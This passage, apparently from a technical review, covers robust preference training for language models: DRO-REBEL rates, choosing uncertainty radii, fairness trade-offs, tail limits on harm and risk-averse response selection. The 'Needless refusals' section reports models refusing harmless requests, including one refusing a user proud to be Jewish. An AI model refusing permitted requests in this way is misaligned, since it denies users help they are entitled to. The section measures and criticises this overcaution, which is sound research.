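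### DRO-REBEL and the price of coverage

DRO-REBEL builds on REBEL, which turns reinforcement learning into regression. REBEL samples two responses to a prompt and trains the policy so that the change in the gap between their log-probabilities fits the difference between their learned rewards. DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst-case squared error of this fit over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared uncertainty set.

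Much of the paper is about how quickly the trained parameters approach the ideal parameters for the robust objective. Xu and colleagues had proved that the error for WDPO and KLDPO shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data at the slower rate and four times as much at the faster one. The slower rate comes from an indirect proof. The error in the estimated loss shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, but this limits only the square of the parameter error, so the bound on the parameter error itself shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. Xu and colleagues left open whether a better rate was possible.

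Sahu and Wells prove the same slow rate for DRO-REBEL with smaller constants, and then a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for DRO-REBEL, WDPO and KLDPO. Leaving out constants, their faster bound is

$$\|\hat\theta_n-\theta^\star\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\Delta_n},$$

where $\Delta_n$ limits the difference between the robust loss and the ordinary loss. The bound gives the fast rate only if $\Delta_n$ shrinks as $1/n$, so the radius has to shrink too. For a fixed radius, which is the kind that guards against lasting change, the second term never disappears and $n^{-1/4}$ is still the best rate proved in either paper.

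The table compares the radius that keeps the true distribution inside the set with the radius that gives the fast rate, for 10,000 pairs, ignoring constants. A smoothed Wasserstein distance adds random noise to both distributions before comparing them.

| Distance | Radius for coverage | Radius for the fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| KL or chi-squared | $1/n$ = 0.0001 | $1/n^2$ = 0.00000001 |
| Total variation | $1/\sqrt n$ = 0.01 | $1/n$ = 0.0001 |
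| Smoothed Wasserstein | $1/\sqrt n$ = 0.01 | $1/n$ = 0.0001 |
| Wasserstein, 50 dimensions | $n^{-1/50}$ = 0.83 | $1/n$ = 0.0001 |

The fast-rate radius leaves very little robustness. The worst-case loss over a chi-squared set exceeds the average by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. With $\varepsilon=1/n^2$ and 10,000 pairs, this excess is a hundredth of the standard error of the average loss. Sahu and Wells acknowledge that the method then behaves like ordinary training and that the true distribution may lie outside the set.

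Sahu and Wells conclude that a radius large enough for coverage slows the rate to $n^{-1/4}$. They present this as proved in one place and as a hypothesis in another, and it appears to be too pessimistic for chi-squared sets. Any reweighting within a radius of $\varepsilon$ changes the average gradient by at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation of the gradients. If the loss is strongly convex, as their theory assumes, the best parameters move by at most a proportional amount. With $\varepsilon=c/n$, this movement shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, just as the sampling error does. Coverage can then make the error several times larger, but it doesn't change the rate. Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar result by Blanchet and Shapiro, in which a radius at the critical rate adds a bias on the same scale as the sampling noise. Sahu and Wells also prove a lower bound, but the proof relies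 on two objectives that can't be distinguished from any data, and a developer knows which objective they chose.

A simulation with 15 preference groups and a linear model shows the slower rate. With the calibrated radii, the set contained the truth about as often as intended, and the parameter error fell at close to $n^{-1/4}$. With a radius proportional to $1/n^2$, the error fell at close to $n^{-1/2}$, but coverage collapsed. If the argument above is right, the error with the calibrated radii should fall at the faster rate in larger samples. At 16,000 observations, a larger radius increased both coverage and excess worst-case risk, and the 90% and 95% radii were near the bend in the curve relating the two. Sahu and Wells did not attempt this test on a language model, because the true parameters and group shares are unknown in that setting, so coverage can't be checked.

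Their language-model experiments compare the distances but don't test the calibrated radii. On the emotion task Xu and colleagues used, the chi-squared version's reward stayed steadiest as the mixture of fear and anger shifted. On the ArmoRM scores, all three robust versions of REBEL did better than robust DPO on qualities absent from training. In a third experiment, the researchers trained Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts and tested them on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which training raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

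| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| WDPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The chi-squared version beats ordinary REBEL by 3.5 and 3.0 points. The three distances differ by at most 1.2 points, and the stated uncertainties range from 1.1 to 1.6 points, so it is unclear which distance is best. Ordinary REBEL does about as well as KLDPO, so changing the training algorithm helped about as much as making DPO robust.

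The chi-squared radius is also hard to interpret because the printed training loss has a factor of $\sqrt{2\rho}$ where the dual for this divergence should have $\sqrt{1+\rho}$. For any radius $\rho$ below one half, the printed expression has no minimum over its threshold $\eta$, so the working code must either use larger radii or restrict the search.

### Choosing the radius from results

Cross-validation is the most popular method for choosing the radius in practice, according to *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*. The developer splits the data into $k$ parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for every part and every candidate radius. Five parts and six radii require 30 training runs, which are easy for a stock-ordering problem but require a lot of compute for a language model. The developer also needs a rule for comparing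 the results. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) considers choosing the lowest average loss, the lowest variance, or a compromise between them, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

A random test split comes from the same population as the training data, so it can't measure how well the model will perform on a different one. In the total variation experiments by Mandal and colleagues, the DPO radius with the highest held-out accuracy on the training distribution had the lowest accuracy on the unfamiliar HHH Alignment data. Holding out whole groups, topics or time periods gives a more relevant test, provided the future shift resembles the shift between the training data and the held-out data.

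Measuring the worst-case loss directly on held-out data tends to underestimate it when the sample is small. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) proves this for entropic risk, $\tau\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell/\tau}]$, which is the main term in the dual of a KL set. Suppose one pair in 1,000 has a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.5, the true entropic risk is 1.60. About nine in ten test sets of 100 pairs contain no high-loss pair and give an estimate of 0.50. The average estimate over all such test sets is 0.71. A developer who relied on one of these estimates would usually underestimate the risk of a policy that fails badly but rarely.

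Another option is to compare policies with a stronger reward model, which works only if that model is accurate on the unusual responses that training produces. A grid search over the assumed correlation, as in the work on correlated proxies, also needs a trusted measure of success. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that all the methods it compares can get worse after the policy drifts too far from the initial model. This is a reason to let the radius grow as the policy drifts, but the developer then has to know how fast the reward model's errors grow.

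*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* avoids a separate choice. If the uncertainty about a response's reward is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.4, and halving $\beta$ doubles it. The developer still has to know $\sigma$, and an ensemble whose members share a mistake will underestimate it.

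### Why the worst-case score cannot choose its own radius

Enlarging a set can never improve the worst case, because the opponent can still choose anything it could before. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the best guaranteed value is 0.8 when A's share is fixed at 80%. It falls to 0.66 when the share may move by 20 points and to 0.636 when any mixture is possible. A developer who chose the radius with the highest guaranteed value would therefore always choose zero.

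Testing all the policies at one fixed radius doesn't show which radius to choose either. Unless optimization fails, the policy trained for that radius scores best by definition, so the developer's choice of test determines the winner. The score is useful for checking whether optimization worked, but choosing the radius requires outside evidence, such as results from a later period or ratings by people who were not in the training data.

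Held-out data can at least show that a radius is too small. If the held-out loss exceeds the worst-case loss by more than sampling error can explain, the true distribution is almost certainly outside the set. Large radii pass this test easily, so a developer would look for the smallest radius that passes. The test covers only the population that supplied the held-out data.

### A set built from the comparison graph

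A single radius treats well-measured and poorly measured responses alike. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference, give each response its own margin of error, based on how often people compared it with others. For each prompt, they draw a graph whose points are the responses and whose connections carry the number of comparisons $N_{ij}$. The graph's Laplacian matrix $L$ satisfies

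$$v^\top Lv=\sum_{i<j}N_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

With $v$ as the error in the estimated rewards, this expression is large when the estimate gets a frequently compared pair wrong. They prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\rho=\frac{C}{\gamma^2}\Big(A+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where $A$ is the number of responses, $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. The reward of response $a$ can then be wrong by at most $\kappa_a=\sqrt{\rho\,(L^\dagger)_{aa}}$, where $L^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$. The robust policy multiplies each probability in the ordinary DPO policy by $e^{-\kappa_a/\beta}$ and rescales, with no retraining.

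Suppose people compared responses 1 and 2 a hundred times and responses 2 and 3 four times. With $\rho=1$, the margins of error for the three responses are 0.18, 0.17 and 0.34. At $\beta=0.1$, the correction leaves the odds between the first two almost unchanged and cuts the odds of response 3 against response 2 to about a fifth. If people had compared every pair equally often, the three penalties would be equal and cancel, however large the radius.

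The radius given by the theorem is much larger than 1. For three responses with rewards between −1 and 1, and a 95% guarantee, $\rho$ is about 544 even if $C=1$. The margin of error for response 3 is then 7.8, although the reward range is only 2 units wide. The theorem also requires comparisons that connect all the responses to a prompt, while a typical preference dataset has one comparison per prompt, which leaves out all but two of the possible responses.

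In a small simulated world with risky and safe actions, the robust policy earned 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. The language-model test, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, used an ambiguity score instead of the graph, so it provides no evidence about the graph-based set. In that test, preference accuracy stayed at 58%, and the average log-probability gap rose from 21.97 to 23.05.

### Separate budgets and shared budgets

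The last step of that method replaces the Laplacian bound, which limits the errors jointly, with a separate margin of error for each response. Under the joint bound, the model can't overrate every response at once, because the true and estimated rewards each sum to zero. The separate margins drop this restriction and allow the model to overrate every response by its full margin.

A set that gives each response, prompt or state its own budget is called rectangular. DPO-PRO's set is rectangular because each pair has its own range of label probabilities. The set corresponding to the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is also rectangular, because it applies a separate condition to each prompt. The KL set over whole preference pairs has a shared budget, so putting extra weight on one pair leaves less of the budget for the others.

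In a simple example, a model answers ten equally common prompts. For each, it can give a standard answer with a known reward of 0 or a new answer with a learned reward of 0.6. The developer believes the reward model may overrate a new answer by up to 1 unit.

If every prompt has its own unit of error, the set allows ten units in total, and each new answer could be worth −0.4. The robust policy therefore never gives a new answer, and its guaranteed gain is 0. If the ten prompts share a single unit, a policy that always gives the new answer gains at least $6-1=5$ in total, or 0.5 per prompt, so the robust policy gives the new answer on every prompt.

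But the shared budget guarantees only the average. If the whole error falls on one prompt, people who ask that question get −0.4. That may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for medicine doses. A shared budget also makes the policy for one prompt depend on the others. If only one of the ten prompts had a promising new answer, the robust policy would not give it, because the opponent could put the entire unit of error there. With two such prompts, the guaranteed total is $1.2-1=0.2$, so the policy would give both new answers.

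Giving each prompt a tenth of a unit would rule out a large error on any single prompt, so it would not be an equivalent compromise. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses a budget introduced by Bertsimas and Sim that limits both the individual errors and their total. If each of $S$ errors is at most $\tau$, the budget limits the total to $\sqrt S\,\tau$, since independent errors partly cancel. For the ten prompts, this limit is about 3.2 units and the guaranteed gain is 0.28 per prompt. To use this limit, the developer has to know that the errors are nearly independent. If a reward model overrates long answers, it makes the same mistake on many prompts, and the pessimism of separate budgets may be justified.

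Separate budgets are also easier to compute with, because the opponent's problem splits into one small problem per prompt. A shared budget is not always hard to handle. In the example, the opponent uses it where the policy is most likely to give the new answer, and a KL set over preference pairs needs only a search for one temperature. Shared budgets become harder in tasks with many steps, where an error at one step changes the situations the model meets later. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard when several linear constraints tie the uncertain transitions together. The paper itself studies a narrower class with one global constraint. The shared KL budget in Robust Nash Alignment creates a similar obstacle even without later steps.

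## What average helpfulness is given up

Training for a larger set of possible truths usually means accepting a lower average. The earlier example with two groups is small enough to work out the price exactly. Group A, with 80% of users, values the three responses at 1, 0 and 0.7, and group B values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. Suppose the developer maximizes a blend of the two aims:

$$(1-w)\times\text{average value}+w\times\text{value for the worse-off group}.$$

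Response 1 scores $0.8(1-w)$ and response 3 scores $0.68-0.08w$. The mixed policy, which gives response 3 with probability 10/11 and response 2 otherwise, scores $7/11$ at every $w$.

| Weight $w$ | Best policy | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Response 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1/6 to 6/11 | Response 3 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Above 6/11 | Mixed | 0.636 | 0.636 |

Moving from response 1 to response 3 lowers average helpfulness by 0.12 and raises the worse-off group from 0 to 0.6, a gain five times the loss. The last step lowers the average by about 0.044 and raises the worse-off group by about 0.036, so the group gains less than the average loses. A developer who compared only the two ends of this curve would miss that response 3 achieves 94% of the worse-off group's total gain with about three quarters of the total loss in average helpfulness.

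The weight $w$ also acts as a radius, because the blend equals the worst average over all populations in which each group keeps at least $1-w$ of its real share. A's share can then fall by up to $0.8w$, which is 0.13 at $w=1/6$ and 0.44 at $w=6/11$, the same total variation radii at which the policy changed before. Maximizing CVaR, the average value among the worst-served fraction $a$ of users, gives the same three policies. It selects response 1 for $a$ above 0.6, response 3 for $a$ between about 0.31 and 0.6, and the mixed policy below that.

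Changing the weights or the CVaR level makes the policy jump from one corner of the curve to the next, while a constraint can reach the points between. If the average must stay at or above 0.75, the best policy for the worse-off group gives response 1 in 58% of cases and response 3 in 42%, and B gets 0.25. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* uses constraints of this kind and varies its fairness tolerances and the KL coefficient to move between accuracy and fairness. When the coefficient is large, though, the policy stays near the reference policy and a fairer reward changes little.

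Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that every point on the curve solves some weighted problem if both the losses and the class of models are convex. The example is convex if the model can choose at random between responses, but not if it must always give the same one. Suppose a fourth response is worth 0.825 to A and 0.3 to B, for an average of 0.72. No other single response beats it on both the average and the worse-off group, yet no value of $w$ selects it. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) warns of a similar problem in language models, where a search over weights may even produce models that serve only one objective.

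### When protection is free and when everyone pays

There is no trade-off between average and worst-group performance when one policy can be best for every group at once. Martinez and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible classifier, this happens if the group makes no difference to the correct answer once the model has seen the input, or if the input reveals the group. GR-DPO meets the second condition by putting the group's name in the prompt.

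A robust method can also raise the average when ordinary training was working badly. KLDPO raised the mean score on six benchmarks for every Llama model size tested, and MaxMin-RLHF helped the minority without lowering the majority's win rates. Such gains depend on the baseline, so a developer who already tunes ordinary training carefully should expect smaller ones.

Some loss is unavoidable when a single policy serves people who want opposite things and the policy can't tell them apart. Every group can also lose. Training can focus mostly on a hard or noisy group without improving results for it, while the model gets worse for everyone else. This happened on the law school admission data that Lahoti and colleagues used, where worst-case training over a chi-squared set lowered the AUC overall and for the worst-off group. Training a language model on worst-case reward likewise ended with a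 lower gold reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Papers on robust preference training don't always report average helpfulness, so it can be hard to tell whether a method gave any up. The main comparison for SharedRep-RLHF reports scores only for the minority group. Mandal and colleagues measure how accurately a model orders pairs of responses, which is a weak guide to how helpful its own responses are. The DPO-PRO experiments do measure the loss, which was about three percentage points of win rate at the largest radius with clean labels.

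### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) defines levelling down as making better-served groups worse off purely to close a gap, which hurts some people and helps nobody. Its example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also produces some false alarms. Once further flags would reduce accuracy too much, the developer can still close the remaining gap by missing more cancers among white patients, but this doesn't benefit any Black patients.

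Common fairness methods take the second step because they select the most accurate model that has equal rates across groups. The way to equalize rates that loses the least accuracy is to change the predictions the model is least sure of, which occur in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both reached parity partly by lowering the better-served group's results. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group.

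A worst-group objective never rewards levelling down, because hurting the better-off group does nothing for the worst-off one, but the objective may still allow it. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats fair learning as a bargaining problem, distinguishes two kinds of Pareto optimality. A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no alternative makes every group better off, and fully Pareto optimal if no alternative helps one group without hurting another. Minimizing the largest group loss guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, which is why so many policies tied in the earlier example, where group C got 0.1 from every response.

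Minimax Pareto fairness closes this loophole. Martinez and colleagues consider only classifiers that are Pareto optimal in the full sense and pick the one with the smallest worst-group loss. They prove that any classifier with equal losses across groups does no better than theirs for any group. In one test, they predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The table gives accuracy in percent.

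| Method | Average | Worst group | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalized | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Returns diminish here, as in the example. Equal sampling raises worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points for each point of average accuracy lost, and moving from there to minimax Pareto raises it by 1.8 points per point lost. Equalizing afterwards lowers the average by another 3.8 points without improving the worst group's accuracy.

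The 13-point fall in average accuracy also overstates what patients lose. Most patients survive, so a model can be accurate on average while missing most of the deaths, which are what doctors need it to predict. On income prediction, every method had a worst-group accuracy between 80% and 81%, so there was little worst-group accuracy to gain by giving up average accuracy.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates, so that no group has to get worse to match another. In the two-group example, a minimum of 0.3 leads to an even split between responses 1 and 3. A gets 0.85, B gets 0.3, and the average is 0.74.

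### The average or the worst-off

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about which point on the curve is right, and none of this settles the question. In the 1950s John Harsanyi argued that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society. A judge who maximizes expected utility would then choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. In the example, a judge with an 80% chance of being in group A would choose response 1.

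John Rawls also asked people to choose without knowing who they would be, but he denied that they could assign probabilities. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people choosing once for a whole lifetime, when some outcomes would be intolerable, would follow the maximin rule and make the worst position as good as possible. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone following the maximin rule would turn down a much better job in another city because the flight there might crash.

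Rawls ignores probabilities partly because he assumes they are unknown, and how well that reason holds depends on the uncertainty set. It fails for user groups when a developer knows their sizes, as is often the case, for example that group B makes up 20% of users. It is stronger for a reward model's errors on responses unlike any in the data. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and he wrote in 1974 that it does not apply to small-scale matters such as how a doctor treats patients. Someone who cites him in support of worst-group training has to explain why a chatbot is more like a basic institution than a small-scale matter.

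Two other views lie between these positions. Leximin, which economists associate with Amartya Sen, is the maximin rule with ties broken in favour of the next worst-off. Unlike plain maximin, it rules out losses that benefit no one, but it still accepts any loss to the better-off for the smallest gain to the worst-off. Prioritarians, following Derek Parfit, hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, without giving anyone absolute priority. One version of this view maximizes the average of the square root of each group's value. In the example, this means choosing response 1 with probability 0.63 and response 3 otherwise, which gives A 0.89 and B 0.22. If the square root applies to each answer a person receives instead of to the group's average, the best choice is always response 3.

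Maximizing the average, as Harsanyi's criterion does, requires comparing the size of gains across people. Rawls's criterion requires comparing how well off people are in order to find the worst-off, and prioritarianism requires both comparisons. Preference pairs do not show how well off anyone is, so they suit Harsanyi's criterion better than Rawls's, whatever the moral arguments for each.

When a language model knows what each user wants, it can give each one a different answer, so the conflict in the example disappears and the model doesn't need a single compromise. But predicting one user's preferences well does not show that a system serves the rest, so Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a separate aim from representing a population. They also show that an aggregate can be badly misleading. If two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, a model that reverses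 the two figures still matches the overall 50% exactly. Personalization also doesn't resolve the conflict when a request would harm somebody other than the user.

### Average and tail limits on harm

Developers usually handle such requests with a limit on harm. Safe RLHF (2023), for example, trains a cost model alongside the reward model. The cost $C(x,y)$ is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Training then maximizes the policy's reward while keeping its average cost below a threshold.

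Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that very safe responses can offset unsafe ones under an average limit, which they call safety compensation. If the responses to two prompts have harm scores $C$ of −10 and 5, where a positive score is unsafe, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe. Their method, RePO, penalizes $\mathbb E[\max(C,0)]$, which is 2.5 here and reaches zero only when no response is unsafe. In one test, they started from a model that already met the average limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with RePO reduced the share of unsafe responses, while further training with the average limit did not.

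Two later methods still constrain the average over responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) penalizes $\max(\mathbb E[C],0)$ when the threshold is zero. Because the maximum is taken after averaging, safe responses can again compensate for harmful ones, and the penalty in the example is zero. The paper argues that a limit on every response would make training brittle because the single largest violation would drive it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the model meets its limit with a stated probability. This protects against estimation error but does not prevent compensation between responses.

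The argument about brittleness has some force, because under a per-prompt limit the policy must refuse whenever the cost model wrongly rates a full answer as unsafe. Suppose 90% of prompts are harmless and the cost model makes this mistake on 5% of them. A per-prompt limit makes the policy refuse those requests. A limit on the average cost lets the policy answer them, but it also lets the policy answer some dangerous requests.

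A limit on CVaR, the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst prompts, is a compromise between limiting the overall average and limiting the worst case. Suppose nine of ten equally common prompts have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of 12. The overall average is −1.5. The average over the worst half is 0, so a CVaR limit of 0 at that level still lets low costs offset the high one. Over the worst fifth, the average is 4.5, which violates the same limit. In simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, *BCPPO* (2026) found that 18 of 175 trained policies met their average budget while the CVaR of their costs exceeded it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports further violations that the average hides.

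### What tail limits cost in helpfulness

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new policy's costs with the reference policy's at every quantile and requires a minimum total improvement. The weights on the quantiles set the attitude to risk. The total counts only the quantiles that improve, so a policy could meet the constraint while its costs get worse in the tail, unless the weights focus there.

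They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on prompts from the BeaverTails safety dataset. The cost model rated 55% of the starting model's responses as safe. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses to adversarial prompts from the HarmBench benchmark was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Limit | Safe responses | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: wins, losses |
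|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (Safe RLHF) | 93% | – | – |
| All quantiles equally | 92% | Similar | 38.0%, 39.8% |
| Power weights | 96% | Similar | 30.4%, 20.7% |
| Exponential weights | 96% | Similar | 28.0%, 19.9% |
| CVaR | 97% | Lower | 28.6%, 24.9% |

Weights that rise gradually towards the tail raised safety by three points with no clear loss of helpfulness. CVaR raised it by one more point but reduced helpfulness. CVaR also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, because it gives no weight to responses outside the tail. Its lead on HarmBench is well within the variation across the three training runs.

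In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Pythia-70M at different CVaR levels. Each copy was trained to maximize the average over a set share of the worst responses to each prompt, such as the worst 10%, 50% or 90%. They then measured the average over the worst 20% and the worst 80%. Higher is better on both tasks.

| Trained on the worst | Positive film reviews: worst 20% | Worst 80% | Harmlessness: worst 20% | Worst 80% |
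|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.84 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

The film-review task shows the expected trade-off, although scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. The safety task shows no trade-off, and the most cautious policy is best on both measures. But those scores measure only harmlessness, so a policy that refused every request could do well on them. The paper's own method trains one model that takes the risk level as an input. On these two tasks, its scores at risk levels not used in training were within 0.03 of those of separately trained models, except for one harmlessness score that differed by 0.04. A developer could therefore choose a risk level for each use without retraining.

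### Needless refusals

Safety training most visibly reduces helpfulness by making models refuse harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models, mostly small ones from 2025 or earlier. The table gives results for five of them on OR-Bench, a prompt set that includes harmless requests that look risky.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
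|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of unsafe answers and the rate of refusing harmless requests have a correlation of −0.03. Caution can still reduce helpfulness, but this comparison can hide the effect because models also differ in training data and skill. A badly trained model can do poorly on both rates, as Airavata does. Many models could improve substantially on both rates. Llama-3-8B could in principle refuse less and be safer, since Qwen-2.5-7B manages both. A trade-off remains among the best models, where Falcon avoids Qwen's remaining 0.16% of unsafe answers but refuses about twelve times as many harmless requests.

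The refusals also affect some people more than others. On a second benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Comparing a model before and after safety training measures the lost helpfulness more directly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and two safety-tuned versions of it. Needless refusals rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found that needless refusals rose with a competing method. With the paper's own method, the model refused fewer harmless requests, but still a noticeable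 share.

Much of this loss of helpfulness may be avoidable, because refusing a request over a misleading phrase is a mistake that can be corrected without harming anyone. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns to refuse whenever it sees wording that was common in those requests, even harmless wording. Taking these cues into account during training gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering ordinary questions.

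### Hedging when the model answers

A developer can also leave the trained policy alone and apply the worst case when choosing a response. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, sample several candidate responses and collect ratings $R_1,\dots,R_n$ of each. Their rule picks the candidate with the highest value of

$$V=-\frac1b\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-bR_i}\Big),$$

where $b$ sets the degree of caution. This is the lowest average rating an opponent can produce by reweighting the raters, when the opponent pays a KL penalty for doing so.

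Suppose four people rate one response 10, 10, 10 and 2, and all four rate another 7. The first has the higher mean, 8 against 7. At $b=0.1$ it also has the higher value $V$, 7.33 against 7, but at $b=0.5$ its value falls to 4.67 and the rule picks the second. The gap between the mean and $V$ is the risk premium. One version of DARC excludes any candidate whose premium exceeds a cap. Another, DARC-ε, picks the candidate with the least disagreement among those whose value is close to the best. At $b=0.5$, a rater who scores everything 3 points lower than the others also gets 4.5 times the weight of each other rater.

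In a test on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, one group of human raters scored the candidate responses and another group judged the ones chosen from those scores. Choosing the response with the highest mean score gave an average rating of 7.56, and 6.73 on the worst tenth of prompts. DARC-ε reached 8.08 and 7.62. Caution should not raise the average if the ratings are accurate, but the highest mean from a few raters is often partly luck, and DARC probably gains by avoiding responses that scored well by luck. The gain was 0.13 points on the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed least, with 80 of 100 comparisons tied, and 1.04 points on the fifth where they disagreed most.

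Few developers can collect several human ratings for every candidate, so the automated version rewrites each candidate in slightly different styles and measures how much the reward model's score changes. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after adjusting for length and mean reward. In this version the average does fall. With Llama-3.1-8B on the AlpacaEval benchmark, DARC-ε lowered mean reward from 4.52 to 4.38 and reduced the variation between rewrites by a quarter. DARC can also choose only among the responses the model has sampled, so if all of them divide people, the most it can do is pick the least divisive one.
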